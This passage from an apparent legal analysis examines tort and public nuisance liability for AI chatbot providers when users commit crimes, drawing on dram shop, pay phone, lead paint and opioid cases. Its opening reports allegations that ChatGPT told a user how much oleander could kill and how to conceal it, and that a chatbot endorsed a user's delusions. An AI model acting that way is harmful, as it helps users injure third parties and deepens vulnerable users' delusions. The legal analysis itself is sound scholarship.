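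Gates says that he fell violently ill and, months later, in September 2025, found a handwritten note listing substances and doses, with a reminder to "clear all convos". Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. Gates therefore has to prove that she poisoned him before he can prove that ChatGPT helped. His standard of proof is lower than the prosecutors' was, since a civil jury needs to find only that she more likely than not poisoned him.

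On intent, the complaint calls the chatbot an "echo chamber and amplifier" for the wife's mistrust. On knowledge, it alleges that after she said she feared her husband would use oleander on her, ChatGPT told her how much could be fatal and how someone might hide it. OpenAI could argue that many people would answer a frightened woman's questions about poison. When she asked whether oleander would show up in an autopsy, the chatbot allegedly told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason". Even if a careful model would have refused to answer that question, Gates must show that a refusal would probably have stopped her. OpenAI says it has banned the user and given information to the police.

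### Keeping silent

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have told the police about the shooter. To prove that its silence caused the deaths, they need evidence about whether officers would have visited her after a report, whether they could have removed weapons or detained her, and whether any of this would still have mattered eight months later.

Occasionally, the result of a later report shows what an earlier one would have achieved. In the California Supreme Court's *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), a mother brought an 11-month-old girl to hospital with a broken leg and bruises across her back. The doctor allegedly failed to recognise abuse or report it, and the beatings resumed when the girl went home. About two months later, a different hospital reported her injuries and the authorities took her into protective custody, so an earlier report would probably have had the same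 result. The court allowed the girl's suit against the first doctor and hospital to proceed.

In *Pipitone v. Williams*, as summarised by Justia, a California appeals court ruled for two doctors in 2016 on both duty and causation. The doctors had treated Ryann Bunnell for a foot injury, and her husband later murdered her. Her mother sued the doctors for failing to report suspected abuse. But the mother and Ryann's sister had themselves gone to the police, and Ryann had not cooperated. According to Midpage's summary of the same case, the trial judge excluded an expert's opinion that a report would probably have prevented the murder, because the expert gave no adequate reasons for it.

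In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), the California Supreme Court rejected similar testimony about security at an apartment complex where several men had attacked a delivery worker. Nobody had identified the attackers, who might have been tenants entitled to pass through a locked gate. According to a later appeals court decision, *Sandoval v. Bank of America* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the victim couldn't prove it was "more probable than not" that extra security would have prevented the attack. Four of the seven justices joined the majority. Davies, in *Undercutting Premises Liability*, criticises the decision for upsetting the balance between judge and jury.

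Suppose a careful provider would have reported a user, the report would have had a 60% chance of leading to a police visit before the attack, and a visit would have stopped the attack half the time. The report would then have had a 30% chance of preventing the attack (0.6 × 0.5), and the victim receives nothing rather than 30% of the damages. Even a 50% chance would not be enough. WSHB's *Rams Football Fan Learns That in Order to Score in Court* quotes the rule from Ortega, the spilled-milk case, that a judge must rule for the defendant when the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced".

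The victim might do better by proving that the provider neglected two precautions. If the provider also carelessly let the user open a second account, and keeping him out had a separate 30% chance of stopping him, the chance that he would have got past both precautions is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. That leaves a 51% chance that at least one would have stopped him, which passes the test. In practice the two chances are unlikely to be independent, because a user determined enough to get past one precaution is more likely to get past the other.

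Some states let a patient recover part of the damages when a doctor's mistake reduced the chance of survival. Under that rule, this victim would recover 30% of the damages, but courts have mostly limited it to medical cases.

Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about proof, because courts often relax it when the carelessness is clear. In Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers (1962), a ship's captain didn't turn back for a crewman last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was gone. Nobody could show that a search would have found him alive, but the court made the shipowner pay in full. In Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and no witness saw how. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them. Victims could use Haft against a provider that kept no logs, since the provider's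 choice would have deprived them of evidence. But the same court declined to shift the burden of proof for Saelzler three decades later, so a California judge might not extend Haft to AI.

### When a crime breaks the connection

Even a victim who proves cause in fact can lose if the court treats the user's crime as a superseding cause. Under section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a deliberate crime is a superseding cause even if the defendant's negligence gave the criminal the opportunity. This rule does not apply if the defendant realised, or should have realised, that someone was likely to use such an opportunity to commit that kind of crime.

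Section 449 is more direct. As in Vesely, another person's act doesn't prevent liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless, and the section applies this even to crimes. Landeros applied the section to the doctor's failure to report child abuse. A principal reason to report abuse is that it is likely to continue, so the later beatings did not break the causal connection as a matter of law.

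Section 449 fits many claims about AI misuse. Providers train models to refuse to help plan a poisoning because some users may want to poison someone. If a provider carelessly leaves out that training and a user poisons someone, the omission was careless because of the risk of that crime. The same reasoning covers a company that ignores a credible threat from a user, if it had a duty to act.

Ramakrishnan cites United States v. Stevens (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The ruling was about duty, but it shows that the court does not treat a murderer's intervention as an automatic defence. A provider would answer that chatbots, unlike anthrax, have a great many innocent uses.

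The victim's injury still has to be the kind of harm that made the provider's conduct careless. Suppose a provider was careless only because its chatbot made lonely teenagers dependent on it. If one of them later uses the chatbot to plan a robbery, the robbery is not that kind of harm. In Soelberg's case, the plaintiffs have to show that the danger of endorsing a user's delusions included violence against other people as well as suicide. That seems plausible when the delusion is that someone is trying to kill the user.

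Whether a harm was foreseeable can also depend on how broadly a court describes it. Lior argues for a broad description when AI systems pursue the wrong goals, because companies already know that this general problem exists. The same choice arises with misuse, because a provider can easily foresee that a user will attack someone but not that a particular user will poison her husband with oleander.

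### Why bars do worse in assault cases

Most dram shop cases involve a drunk driver, who is careless but rarely means to hit anyone. Misuse of AI is deliberate, so cases in which a bar's customer assaulted or murdered someone are a closer comparison, and bars have often won those.

In the Texas Supreme Court's *Phan Son Van v. Pena* (1999), a food store had allegedly sold beer to underage gang members. Later that night, six of the gang members sexually assaulted and murdered two girls, aged 14 and 16, who had walked into the gang's initiation. The court assumed that the sale was negligent but ruled for the store. It drew on section 442 of the Restatement, under which judges consider whether the later act caused a different kind of harm, whether it was extraordinary, whether it was independent of the situation the defendant had created, and how culpable the wrongdoer was. The court considered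 drunk driving a foreseeable result of selling beer to minors, but not these murders.

The Texas Supreme Court relied on similar decisions elsewhere. In Christen v. Lee (1989), the Washington Supreme Court held that a criminal assault is outside the danger that the ban on serving drunk customers is meant to prevent. In Skipper v. United States (1993), a drunk man had murdered his former girlfriend in a military club. The trial judge found cause in fact because the murder probably would not have happened if he had been sober, but the federal appeals court held that the murder was a superseding cause.

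New Jersey's model jury instructions, by contrast, generally treat an assault as a foreseeable result of over-serving. Bars can also lose on claims about security rather than over-serving, as in the California Supreme Court's *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill*, where the beating was the harm the guard should have tried to prevent.

These cases help AI providers less than they seem to. Alcohol lowers a person's inhibitions generally, while a reply about how to hide a poison contributes to a particular crime. The families in Phan also had no evidence that the gang members had behaved alarmingly in the store, only testimony that the group was "hyper and drunk" later. If a user describes a planned attack to a chatbot, the warning is present at the moment of service. Phan would help a provider most in a case where the user asked ordinary questions and the violence came without warning.

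### Dividing the damages

A victim who proves causation may still not collect full damages from the provider. Jurors usually divide the fault by percentage, and the attacker usually gets the largest share. In Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter (1991), a California case about an assault in a bar's car park, the jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim.

Suppose a chatbot user causes $10 million in harm, and a jury assigns 20% of the fault to the provider and 80% to the user. Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share, so the provider owes $2 million. If the user can't pay, the victim never receives the other $8 million. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the whole $10 million from the provider, which may then try to recover $8 million from the user. The provider could therefore pay five times as much under joint liability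 for the same share of fault.

California uses both rules. Wrongdoers are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each owes only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and grief. The California Supreme Court has called the second rule "strict proportionate liability". If $4 million of the $10 million is economic, the provider could owe all of that plus 20% of the remaining $6 million, or $5.2 million in total. Families of murdered children often have large non-economic losses and small economic ones, so joint liability may help them least.

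In Texas, a defendant is generally jointly liable only if it bears more than 50% of the fault, so the provider in this example would owe $2 million. Florida largely abolished joint liability in 2006, but its Supreme Court had held in Merrill Crossings v. McDonald (1997) that a careless business can't reduce its share by blaming a deliberate attacker. The legislature changed that rule in 2023 for owners and operators of property. A chatbot company doesn't clearly fit that description, so it might have to pay the whole $10 million in Florida. British Columbia normally applies joint liability when the victim is blameless, which would matter if its law governs the Tumbler Ridge claims.

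The American Law Institute's later Restatement on apportionment connects this issue to section 449. It would make a defendant that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate attack jointly liable for the attacker's share. Without this rule, the careless defendant would pay less as the jury assigned more blame to the attacker. States don't have to follow the rule, and a provider would argue that a company found 20% at fault should never have to pay 100% of the damages.

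## How public nuisance law reaches a business for its customers' conduct

Many victims will lose because they can't trace their own injury to the AI provider's carelessness. A city that sues a liquor store over the drug market outside can avoid much of this problem, because it doesn't have to prove that the store caused any particular shooting, only that it helped to create or maintain a danger to the neighbourhood. The city usually wants a judge to end the danger, and may not ask for compensation.

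### The elements

The usual definition of a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a public right, comes from section 821B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which dates from 1979. Under that section, an interference may be unreasonable in any of these circumstances:

- The conduct significantly interferes with public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience.
- A statute, ordinance or regulation forbids the conduct.
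- The conduct is continuing or has a long-lasting effect, and the defendant knows or has reason to know that it significantly affects the public right.

The definition is broad partly by design. Kendrick, in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), recounts that an earlier draft covered only criminal conduct. Some members of the American Law Institute objected that this limit would hold back environmental suits, and the final version dropped it.

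A public right is one that people hold in common, such as the use of a road. Dumping rubble across a highway is a public nuisance, while dumping it on a neighbour's lawn is at most a private nuisance, which is an interference with someone's use of their own land. California courts decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the gravity of the harm against the social usefulness of the conduct. The plaintiff must also prove causation, which in California requires only that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in creating the nuisance.

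Courts disagree more about knowledge and control. Section 821B mentions knowledge only in its third circumstance and doesn't mention control, but judges have often required both, especially when somebody other than the defendant did the immediate harm. *Litigating Public Nuisance Claims* (Mullenix, 2023) lists four elements, which include affirmative conduct by the defendant and a nuisance that someone can abate, but not knowledge or control. A business that merely fails to stop its customers hasn't obviously done anything affirmative, but in the traditional cases its ownership of the place where they gather makes up for this.

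### Who may sue, and for what

In 1752 an Englishman asked a court to close a hospital near his home where people went to catch smallpox so they would become immune. The judge refused because the danger was to the public, which meant the attorney general had to bring the suit. Kendrick describes how suits by the attorney general gradually replaced criminal prosecution as the usual way of dealing with public nuisances, because they could stop the harm quickly and a corporation was easier to sue than to prosecute.

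Under the modern American rule, in section 821C of the Restatement (Second), who can sue depends on the remedy. A private person can claim damages only for a harm different in kind from the one the public suffered. If a fallen wall blocks a road, for example, drivers who have to take a detour have no claim, but one who hits the wall in the dark and breaks a leg does. Abatement is available to public officials, people with a special injury of this kind and, in some circumstances, citizens acting for the public. In practice, governments bring nearly all the large cases.

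Abatement aims to prevent future harm, while damages compensate for past harm. A judge can order the defendant to stop an activity, take precautions, or pay someone else to remove the danger. Paying for abatement can cost a company as much as damages would, but the government doesn't have to prove what each victim lost. Courts have also allowed governments to sue for their own past spending on a nuisance for decades.

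### Bars, drug houses and motels

In 1769 the English jurist William Blackstone included disorderly inns, gaming houses and brothels in his list of common nuisances. Their owners were legally responsible for the disorder that customers brought to the neighbourhood. American states later passed statutes applying this idea to particular kinds of premises.

California's drug house law, passed in 1972, makes any building used for selling illegal drugs a nuisance, whether the dealers are the owner, tenants or trespassers. An official or a private citizen can sue the owner, and a judge can close the building for a year and impose a civil penalty, which in the early 1990s could reach $25,000. Los Angeles has used similar suits against gangs. According to the National Gang Center's *Project Tough*, the city attorney names both the gang members and the property owner as defendants, because the owner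 is legally responsible for ending the nuisance.

*Lew v. Superior Court (Byrd)* (1993), a California Court of Appeal decision, is the leading case on what an owner must know and do. The Lews owned a 36-unit apartment complex in Berkeley that had become a centre of the local drug trade. A police sergeant had been there more than 250 times on crime-related matters, and none of the dealers he arrested lived in the building. Seventy-five neighbours sued in small claims court over the gunshots, the fights and their fear. They won $218,325, an average of about $2,900 each.

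The trial judge found that the Lews knew or should have known about the problem and had not done what a reasonable owner would do. They had put up "no trespass" signs, changed some locks and cooperated with the police for a time. But they had no live-in manager, secure fencing or key-card gate.

The Lews argued that they should not have to pay for what strangers did in the street outside. The appeals court answered that the neighbours were suing over how the Lews managed their own property. It also held that the neighbours didn't need to show a special injury, because the nuisance had interfered with the use of their homes and so was private as well as public. The court left open whether an owner who had done nothing wrong could be liable.

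Unlike the Lews, the owners in the California Court of Appeal's *Benetatos v. City of Los Angeles* (2015) ran an ordinary lawful business with no connection to drugs or alcohol, a 24-hour hamburger restaurant called Tam's. Police answered 58 calls there in less than three years, and two people had been killed on the site. When the police wrote to the owner in 2011 suggesting precautions, he left a message saying, "That's a police problem, not mine."

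The city declared Tam's a nuisance and imposed 22 conditions, including shorter hours, cameras, a fence and a security guard. The owners said the guard alone would cost $5,000 to $8,000 a month. They also said they had already removed a pay phone and outdoor tables at the police's request, and had lost 15% of their business without any drop in crime.

The owners of Tam's argued that the neighbourhood caused the crime. The city responded by comparing their restaurant with another Tam's no more than 20 blocks away, which had similar crime around it but was "sparkling clean", closed at night and caused no trouble. The court accepted this as evidence that the way the owners ran their restaurant had caused the nuisance. This kind of comparison shows that a business is attracting crime without proving what caused any single crime, so it can succeed where an individual victim's proof would fail.

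The court took its rule from section 838 of the Restatement (Second). A possessor of land is liable for a nuisance caused by other people's activity there if the possessor knows or has reason to know of it and either consents or fails to take reasonable care to prevent it.

The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Freetown Holdings Company* (2024) applied both earlier cases to Holiday Liquor, a Los Angeles store where gang members sold drugs and filmed music videos. Ten violent crimes had occurred at or near the store in eight years. For about three years, a police officer had repeatedly asked the owner to hire guards, close at midnight and stop selling alcohol in cheap single servings. As far as the officer knew, the owner's only step against crime before the city sued was to install cameras.

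The court upheld an injunction that required all of these measures, including two armed guards every day from 2 p.m. until closing. Once the city had shown that its proposals were reasonable, the owner had to show that the measures' burden on society would outweigh their benefit, and he offered no such evidence. The court said it knew of no earlier order banning single servings, and limited that part of the ruling to the facts of the case.

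The opinion is less clear about what an owner must know. It repeats the test from Lew, under which it is enough that an owner should have known, but later treats "reason to know" in section 838 as recklessness, meaning that the owner consciously disregarded a serious risk. That is stricter than the Restatement's own definition of the phrase. The difference didn't affect the result because the police had repeatedly told the owner about the drug dealing.

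California's 1978 statute shielding alcohol sellers from injury suits didn't protect Holiday Liquor from an order limiting what it could sell and how late it could stay open. A state can therefore exempt a business from compensating its customers' victims and still let a city require it to take precautions.

Most of these disputes never reach an appeals court. In 2018, after at least two years of crime at a McDonald's in downtown Santa Monica, the company agreed to a judgment that ended the restaurant's 24-hour operation (City of Santa Monica, *Santa Monica City Attorney Favorably Resolves Nuisance Abatement Case Against McDonald's*, 2018).

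### Pay phones

Pay phones are a closer comparison than apartment blocks for technology that strangers misuse. *Martinez v. Pacific Bell* (1990), a California Court of Appeal case, concerned two public phones about 20 feet from a parking lot that Alfonso Martinez ran in Berkeley. He alleged that drug dealers used the phones for business and that people who hung around them had attacked him twice. The phone companies refused his request to remove the phones. In February 1989, robbers whom he linked to the phones shot him, and he lost a kidney.

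The court upheld the dismissal of a robbery victim's suit against Pacific Bell, which claimed that the company's phone was a nuisance. It held that even if the phone was a nuisance, the robbers' independent crime was the legal cause of his injuries. The company also had no special relationship with him or the robbers, and no power to police the parking lot. The court compared the company to the owner of a newspaper rack whose customer uses a newspaper to start a fire.

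Martinez also relied on a notice Pacific Bell sent with its bills, describing its policy of removing phones that contributed to a public nuisance. The court held that breaking such a promise would still not have been the proximate cause of the shooting.

Martinez had given a more direct warning than most victims can, so the ruling is a strong precedent in favour of any company whose product is open to "essentially unsupervised use" by the public. But the case was about compensation for one man's injuries, and the court said that a neighbouring landowner might still get an injunction, or damages for a fall in the land's value. Three years later, in Lew, another panel quoted that passage in support of the neighbours, and the panel in Benetatos refused to apply Martinez to an order designed to make future crime less likely.

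West Hollywood's *Pay Telephone Regulation Ordinance*, first passed in 1993, provides for nuisance abatement when the city manager finds that people are using a pay phone for illegal purposes. That same year, merchants in the San Fernando Valley complained that drug dealers and prostitutes were using public phones as an office. *Pacific Bell Plans Anti-Crime Moves*, a Los Angeles Times article, reported that the company said it would block incoming calls, add lighting, move phones into plainer view and stop taking cash. These steps changed features and locations that the company controlled, and did not require it to control its customers.

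### From places to products

Control is the hardest element of nuisance law to apply to products, because a manufacturer usually has no power over a product it sold years ago, whereas the owner of a building can put up a fence at any time. Using nuisance law this way does have some history. Kendrick cites an English list from the 1660s that counted butchers, brewers and apothecaries who sold unfit goods among common nuisances.

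Large suits of this kind became more common in the 1990s, when the states sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. Public nuisance was a central claim, and the companies settled with all fifty states for $246 billion. The litigation produced little law on whether selling a product can be a nuisance, because nearly all of it ended before trial.

California's lead paint case went to trial. Ten local governments sued on behalf of their residents, and a judge sitting without a jury ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. The companies were Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries (maker of the Dutch Boy brand) and ConAgra, which was legally responsible for a paint company called Fuller. The California Court of Appeal upheld most of the judgment in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017).

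The court held that neither making and selling lead paint nor failing to warn about it was enough for liability. The governments had to prove that each company had promoted the paint for use inside homes while actually knowing that this use was hazardous. The court considered such promotion "far more egregious" than selling a defective product. Section 838 requires much less knowledge, but it applies to people who possess the land where the nuisance is.

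The judge could infer actual knowledge if the companies "must have known" of the danger, but not if they merely should have known. In 1910 a lawyer for most of the country's paint makers opposed a bill in Congress that would have required a skull and crossbones on white lead. In the 1930s the lead industry's trade association told its members, including all three defendants, that children were often poisoned by chewing painted woodwork. The companies argued that nobody then understood how small doses in household dust harm children. The court held that they only had to know of a serious risk, not exactly how the lead reached the child.

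On promotion, the judges reviewed hundreds of advertisements and set aside many that concerned only outdoor use or didn't mention a lead paint. The remaining evidence included a 1929 Dutch Boy colouring book that encouraged children to have their playroom painted with white lead.

The companies disputed causation, arguing that owners, painters and architects had chosen the paint and that nobody had shown whose paint was in which house. The court replied that the governments had sued over the promotion, so the brand in each house did not matter. A company's promotion needed to be only "a very minor force" in the spread of lead paint, and the judge could infer that some people had followed the promotional advice. But the court removed all homes built after 1950 from the order, because there was no evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after that year.

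The companies no longer controlled the paint and couldn't enter people's homes to remove it. According to the court, California doesn't require control if the defendant created the nuisance or helped to create it.

The companies also argued that a child poisoned at home suffers a private harm, not a violation of a public right. The court disagreed, describing housing as a resource the whole community needs, like water or electricity.

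The fund would pay to prevent harm from lead by replacing doors and windows coated with lead paint, keeping other painted surfaces intact, repairing water leaks and dealing with contaminated soil. It would not compensate children whom lead had already harmed. The three companies were jointly liable for the whole amount because the harm could not be divided among them.

The California Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in February 2018, according to an update to *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (Neltner, 2017). The case then went back to the trial judge to recalculate the fund without the newer homes. The companies later settled for $305 million, just over a quarter of the original order.

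### The objection that products belong elsewhere

*Lead Paint As A Public Nuisance In California* (Zeman 2017) notes that California's ConAgra decision departed from the appellate courts of every other state that had considered the question. In 2008, for instance, the Rhode Island Supreme Court rejected the state's suit against lead pigment makers, partly because the makers did not control the pigment when it harmed children.

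In 2020 the American Law Institute sided with the majority in a volume of its Restatement (Third) of Torts on economic harm. A comment to section 8 excludes suits against makers of products such as tobacco, firearms and lead paint, calling public nuisance "an inapt vehicle" for them. The reason given is that courts have developed products liability with care for the policies at stake. A products liability plaintiff normally has to prove that the product was defective and injured a particular person, and has to sue within a set period. A government that sues for public nuisance may avoid all three requirements. In 1993 a federal appeals court, ruling on a school district's asbestos claim, warned that nuisance could become a "monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort".

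ConAgra partly answers this objection by requiring actual knowledge and promotion, which are harder to prove than a defect. Its treatment of causation is more vulnerable, because almost any national advertising campaign influences someone.

Kendrick replies that regulation sometimes fails and ordinary tort suits leave the harm without a remedy. In lead paint cases, for example, a child who loses a few IQ points usually can't prove that lead was the reason, let alone whose paint it came from, and products liability would not cover replacing a lead-painted window before it poisons anyone. The cost therefore falls on families and public budgets unless a government can sue. Kendrick accepts that nuisance suits are second-best and would have courts ask in each case whether the suit supports or undermines existing regulation.

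The argument for allowing public nuisance suits is weakest where a legislature has already decided who should pay. In 2007, the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected a lead paint suit partly because state law made property owners responsible for removing the paint. The argument is stronger where nobody has regulated the danger, or where companies have misled the regulator, as governments alleged in more than 3,000 suits over opioid painkillers.

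## What the opioid cases decided

The opioid lawsuits gave American courts their best chance to decide whether selling a lawful product that other people misuse can interfere with a public right. Opioids such as oxycodone are effective against pain but highly addictive. Some patients become dependent on them, and some pills end up with people who have no prescription.

Governments sued companies at every point in the supply chain, from the manufacturers that make the drugs and promote them to doctors, to the distributors that ship them in bulk and the pharmacies that fill the prescriptions. They also sued pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug plans for insurers and decide which drugs a plan will cover and on what terms. Courts have disagreed about liability, partly because the companies held different places in the chain, but more because judges differed in how they treated the detailed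 rules that already governed the trade.

### The duty to report suspicious orders

Under the federal Controlled Substances Act, only people and companies registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) may make, ship or dispense prescription opioids. The system is meant to prevent diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illicit use. The DEA can't watch every registered business closely, so the businesses also have to police themselves. Keenan (2025), in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, an opinion for the federal Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals, explains what this requires of a distributor:

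- It must run a system that identifies suspicious orders, such as those of unusual size or frequency, or those that depart substantially from a normal pattern.
- It must report suspicious orders to the DEA.
- It must then refuse to ship the order, or investigate and ship only if it can determine that diversion is unlikely.

The DEA made clear in 2007 that distributors could not simply report a suspicious order and ship it anyway. Congress wrote the reporting rule into a statute in 2018.

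This duty helped governments prove a nuisance. Because breaking a regulation can itself make an interference unreasonable, a government that proves a breach may not have to show that the pills' harm outweighed the pain they relieved. A distributor also can't easily defend itself by saying it didn't notice a suspicious order when the law required it to look for them.

### A manufacturer in Oklahoma

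Oklahoma sued three groups of opioid manufacturers in 2017. Purdue settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million, which left Johnson & Johnson alone at a 33-day trial without a jury. The state argued that the company knew or should have known how addictive its drugs were. It also argued that the company's marketing led to overprescribing because it told doctors they were undertreating pain, overstated the benefits of opioids and played down the dangers.

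Johnson & Johnson had sold only 3% of the prescription opioids in Oklahoma, but the trial judge held it responsible for the harm from every company's opioids, without subtracting what the others had paid to settle. He ordered it to pay $572 million, then cut that to $465 million to correct a calculation error (Product Law Perspective's *Oklahoma Supreme Court sets aside $465 million public nuisance opioid verdict* (2021)). The money would have paid for 21 government programmes for one year, with half going to addiction treatment. The state wanted 20 years of funding, or about $9.3 billion.

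The state's highest court reversed the judgment by five votes to one in the Supreme Court of Oklahoma's *State ex rel. Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). It gave three reasons:

- *No public right.* The court confined public rights to shared resources such as air and water. Individual patients take opioids, and a large number of individual injuries does not add up to a public one.
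- *No control.* The company could not control how distributors, doctors, pharmacists and patients handled its drugs after it had sold them. It also could not end the epidemic by paying for treatment programmes.
- *No time limit.* Nuisance claims avoid the usual deadlines for suing, so a manufacturer could be liable indefinitely for products it sold decades ago.

The court borrowed an example from an Illinois gun case to show where the state's theory would lead. If the public had a right to be free of others' misuse of lawful products, drivers could assert it against drunk driving, and governments could then bring nuisance suits against brewers, liquor stores and bars. The court thought this would plainly go too far. But many states already hold bars liable for drunk driving, under dram shop statutes that limit who can sue, what they must prove and sometimes how much they can collect. The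 example is therefore a better argument against using nuisance law to get around those limits than against holding sellers liable at all.

The decision has limited force outside Oklahoma because the court was applying a 1910 state statute, which it had confined in earlier cases to crimes and harm involving property.

### Pharmacies in San Francisco and Ohio

A pharmacy has much more control than a manufacturer does, because its pharmacists see each prescription and can refuse to fill it. In 2022, after a trial without a jury, a federal judge in San Francisco held Walgreens liable for "substantially contributing" to the city's opioid epidemic (quoted in Keenan). He found that over about 15 years its pharmacies had filled hundreds of thousands of prescriptions that showed warning signs without adequately investigating them. Many came from doctors with suspect prescribing patterns. The company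 had not given its pharmacists enough time or staff to check.

In San Francisco's case against Walgreens, the judge inferred that many of the opioid prescriptions the company had filled without adequate checks had no legitimate medical purpose, and that some of the pills reached illicit users. The city did not have to trace particular pills to particular overdoses. Walgreens settled for $230 million in 2023, before the judge decided how much it should pay to abate the nuisance.

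Two Ohio counties, Lake and Trumbull, brought a similar case against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. The counties said the chains had helped perpetuate the epidemic by filling prescriptions without proper controls (Network for Public Health Law, *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*). A federal jury found the chains responsible, and a judge ordered them to pay $650.9 million (Loveland Magazine, *Opioid judgment against pharmacy chains not allowed under product liability law*).

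The pharmacies' appeal depended on the wording of Ohio's product liability statute. The legislature had added a paragraph saying that a product liability claim "also includes" a public nuisance claim over the sale or marketing of a product. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), the counties read this as an example of claims the statute already covered, while the pharmacies read it as an expansion. The difference mattered because the statute abolishes common law product liability claims, and the counties wanted money for abatement rather than ordinary compensation.

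The pharmacies won in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024), where the Supreme Court of Ohio held that the state's product liability statute bars public nuisance claims over the sale of products. The ruling removed the legal basis for the $650.9 million award but did not decide whether the pharmacies had interfered with a public right. Under the statute, a city suing an AI provider would have a reason to argue that a hosted model is a service, although someone suing over a defective model would usually want to call it a product.

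### Three distributors in Huntington

Huntington, West Virginia, and the surrounding Cabell County have nearly 150,000 residents between them. By 2017, more than 10% were or had been addicted to opioids. The two local governments sued AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, which distribute about 90% of the country's opioids.

All three companies had systems for finding suspicious orders. They set a monthly limit for each pharmacy, held any order that reached it, and had staff decide whether the order was suspicious. AmerisourceBergen set its limit at three times the average of the pharmacy's orders over the previous four months. The companies showed their systems to the DEA, which did not object.

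The local governments relied on records of how the companies used these systems. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders that exceeded one Cabell County pharmacy's limit and reported 16 of them, about 2%. The companies often raised a pharmacy's limit as its orders approached it. One AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were close to their limits, so they could ask for an increase and the company could avoid reporting "a bunch of orders". A McKesson employee called that company's increases "almost automatic".

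A limit based on a customer's own past orders also rises as the customer buys more. Under AmerisourceBergen's formula, a pharmacy that averages 10,000 pills a month would have a limit of 30,000. If it bought 29,000 a month for four months, it would stay under that limit, and its recalculated limit would be 87,000.

The distributors also had access to data that could have identified two of the doctors behind the orders, Deleno Webb and Philip Fisher of Cabell County. Together they prescribed more than 24 million pills or other doses, and both eventually lost their licences. One pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list of frequent prescribers that included them.

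The trial judge, David Faber, ruled for the distributors in 2022. In his view, the law required them only to avoid supplying pharmacies that were essentially part of the illicit market. He also held that doctors' overprescribing, pharmacists' dispensing and illegal diversion were intervening causes that ended any responsibility they had.

The Fourth Circuit vacated his judgment in October 2025. West Virginia's highest court had declined to say whether distributing opioids could be a public nuisance, so the federal judges had to predict its answer. They predicted it would say yes, because the state defined public nuisance broadly and had never excluded products. Keenan reasoned that a nuisance suit can help people who never used the product but whose community suffered from it. This reasonably answers Oklahoma's view that opioid injuries are individual, since in Cabell County crime rose and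 the number of children in foster care doubled.

The court also held that Faber had misunderstood the reporting duty, which applies to every order, not just to a pharmacy's general character. This mistake affected his ruling on causation. If the distributors had helped pharmacies avoid reports, they might share responsibility for what happened to the pills. Someone else's later act would end that responsibility only if it was the sole proximate cause, which the distributors would have to prove. Faber would therefore have to ask whether the distributors could have foreseen the overprescribing and diversion.

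Faber had rejected the local governments' request for $2.5 billion to spend over about 15 years on prevention, treatment and recovery. He thought abatement meant stopping the defendants' conduct. The Fourth Circuit held that abatement could also mean paying to repair the conditions the conduct had caused, although a judge could strike out parts of the plan.

*Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim* (Alexander, 2025) criticises the court for broadening West Virginia law. Federal courts are supposed to avoid creating new state claims without guidance from the state's highest court. The Fourth Circuit had little guidance, though two of the five judges on West Virginia's highest court had said they would allow such a claim.

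The Fourth Circuit did not find the distributors liable. In January 2026 the distributors argued to the trial court that its earlier factual findings still stood, including its judgements about which witnesses to believe (Mealey's, *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand* (2026)). If the trial court agrees, the local governments could lose again even under the correct reading of the duty.

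### Baltimore and Maryland's highest court

Baltimore stayed out of the national settlements and sued on its own. In November 2024 a jury awarded it $266 million against McKesson and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora). The city said the two companies had "recklessly" sent more than 300 million oxycodone pills into Baltimore between 2006 and 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore’s $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026).

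According to The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper, the city argued that the legal pills created a large group of users, who turned to heroin and fentanyl when a federal crackdown made the pills scarce. This theory of causation was ambitious because it partly blamed the distributors for overdoses from drugs they had never sold. The judge reduced the award to $152 million. The city accepted the lower amount but appealed, and so did the companies.

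While those appeals were pending, Maryland's highest court decided a case about a different part of the supply chain. Anne Arundel County had sued pharmacy benefit managers, mail-order pharmacies and retail pharmacies. The county alleged that they had worked with manufacturers on deceptive marketing, given opioids preferred status in drug plans, and ignored signs of misuse in their own data. A federal judge had paused the case before trial to ask the Maryland court whether state law allowed such a claim.

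*Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland* (2026) ruled against public nuisance liability. Booth wrote for the majority that there is no public right to be free of the effects of a lawful product being "diverted, misused, or abused", because such a right would let governments sue fast-food restaurants over obesity. But the court rejected the companies' broader argument that a nuisance must involve real property.

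Booth added that the court would have refused the claim even if it had found a public right. Federal and state agencies already regulate opioids at every stage, and Maryland pharmacists must check a doubtful prescription with the doctor who wrote it, then refuse it if the doubt remains. The legislature had approved the companies' conduct if they followed the rules, and the agencies were better placed than judges or juries to deal with any violations.

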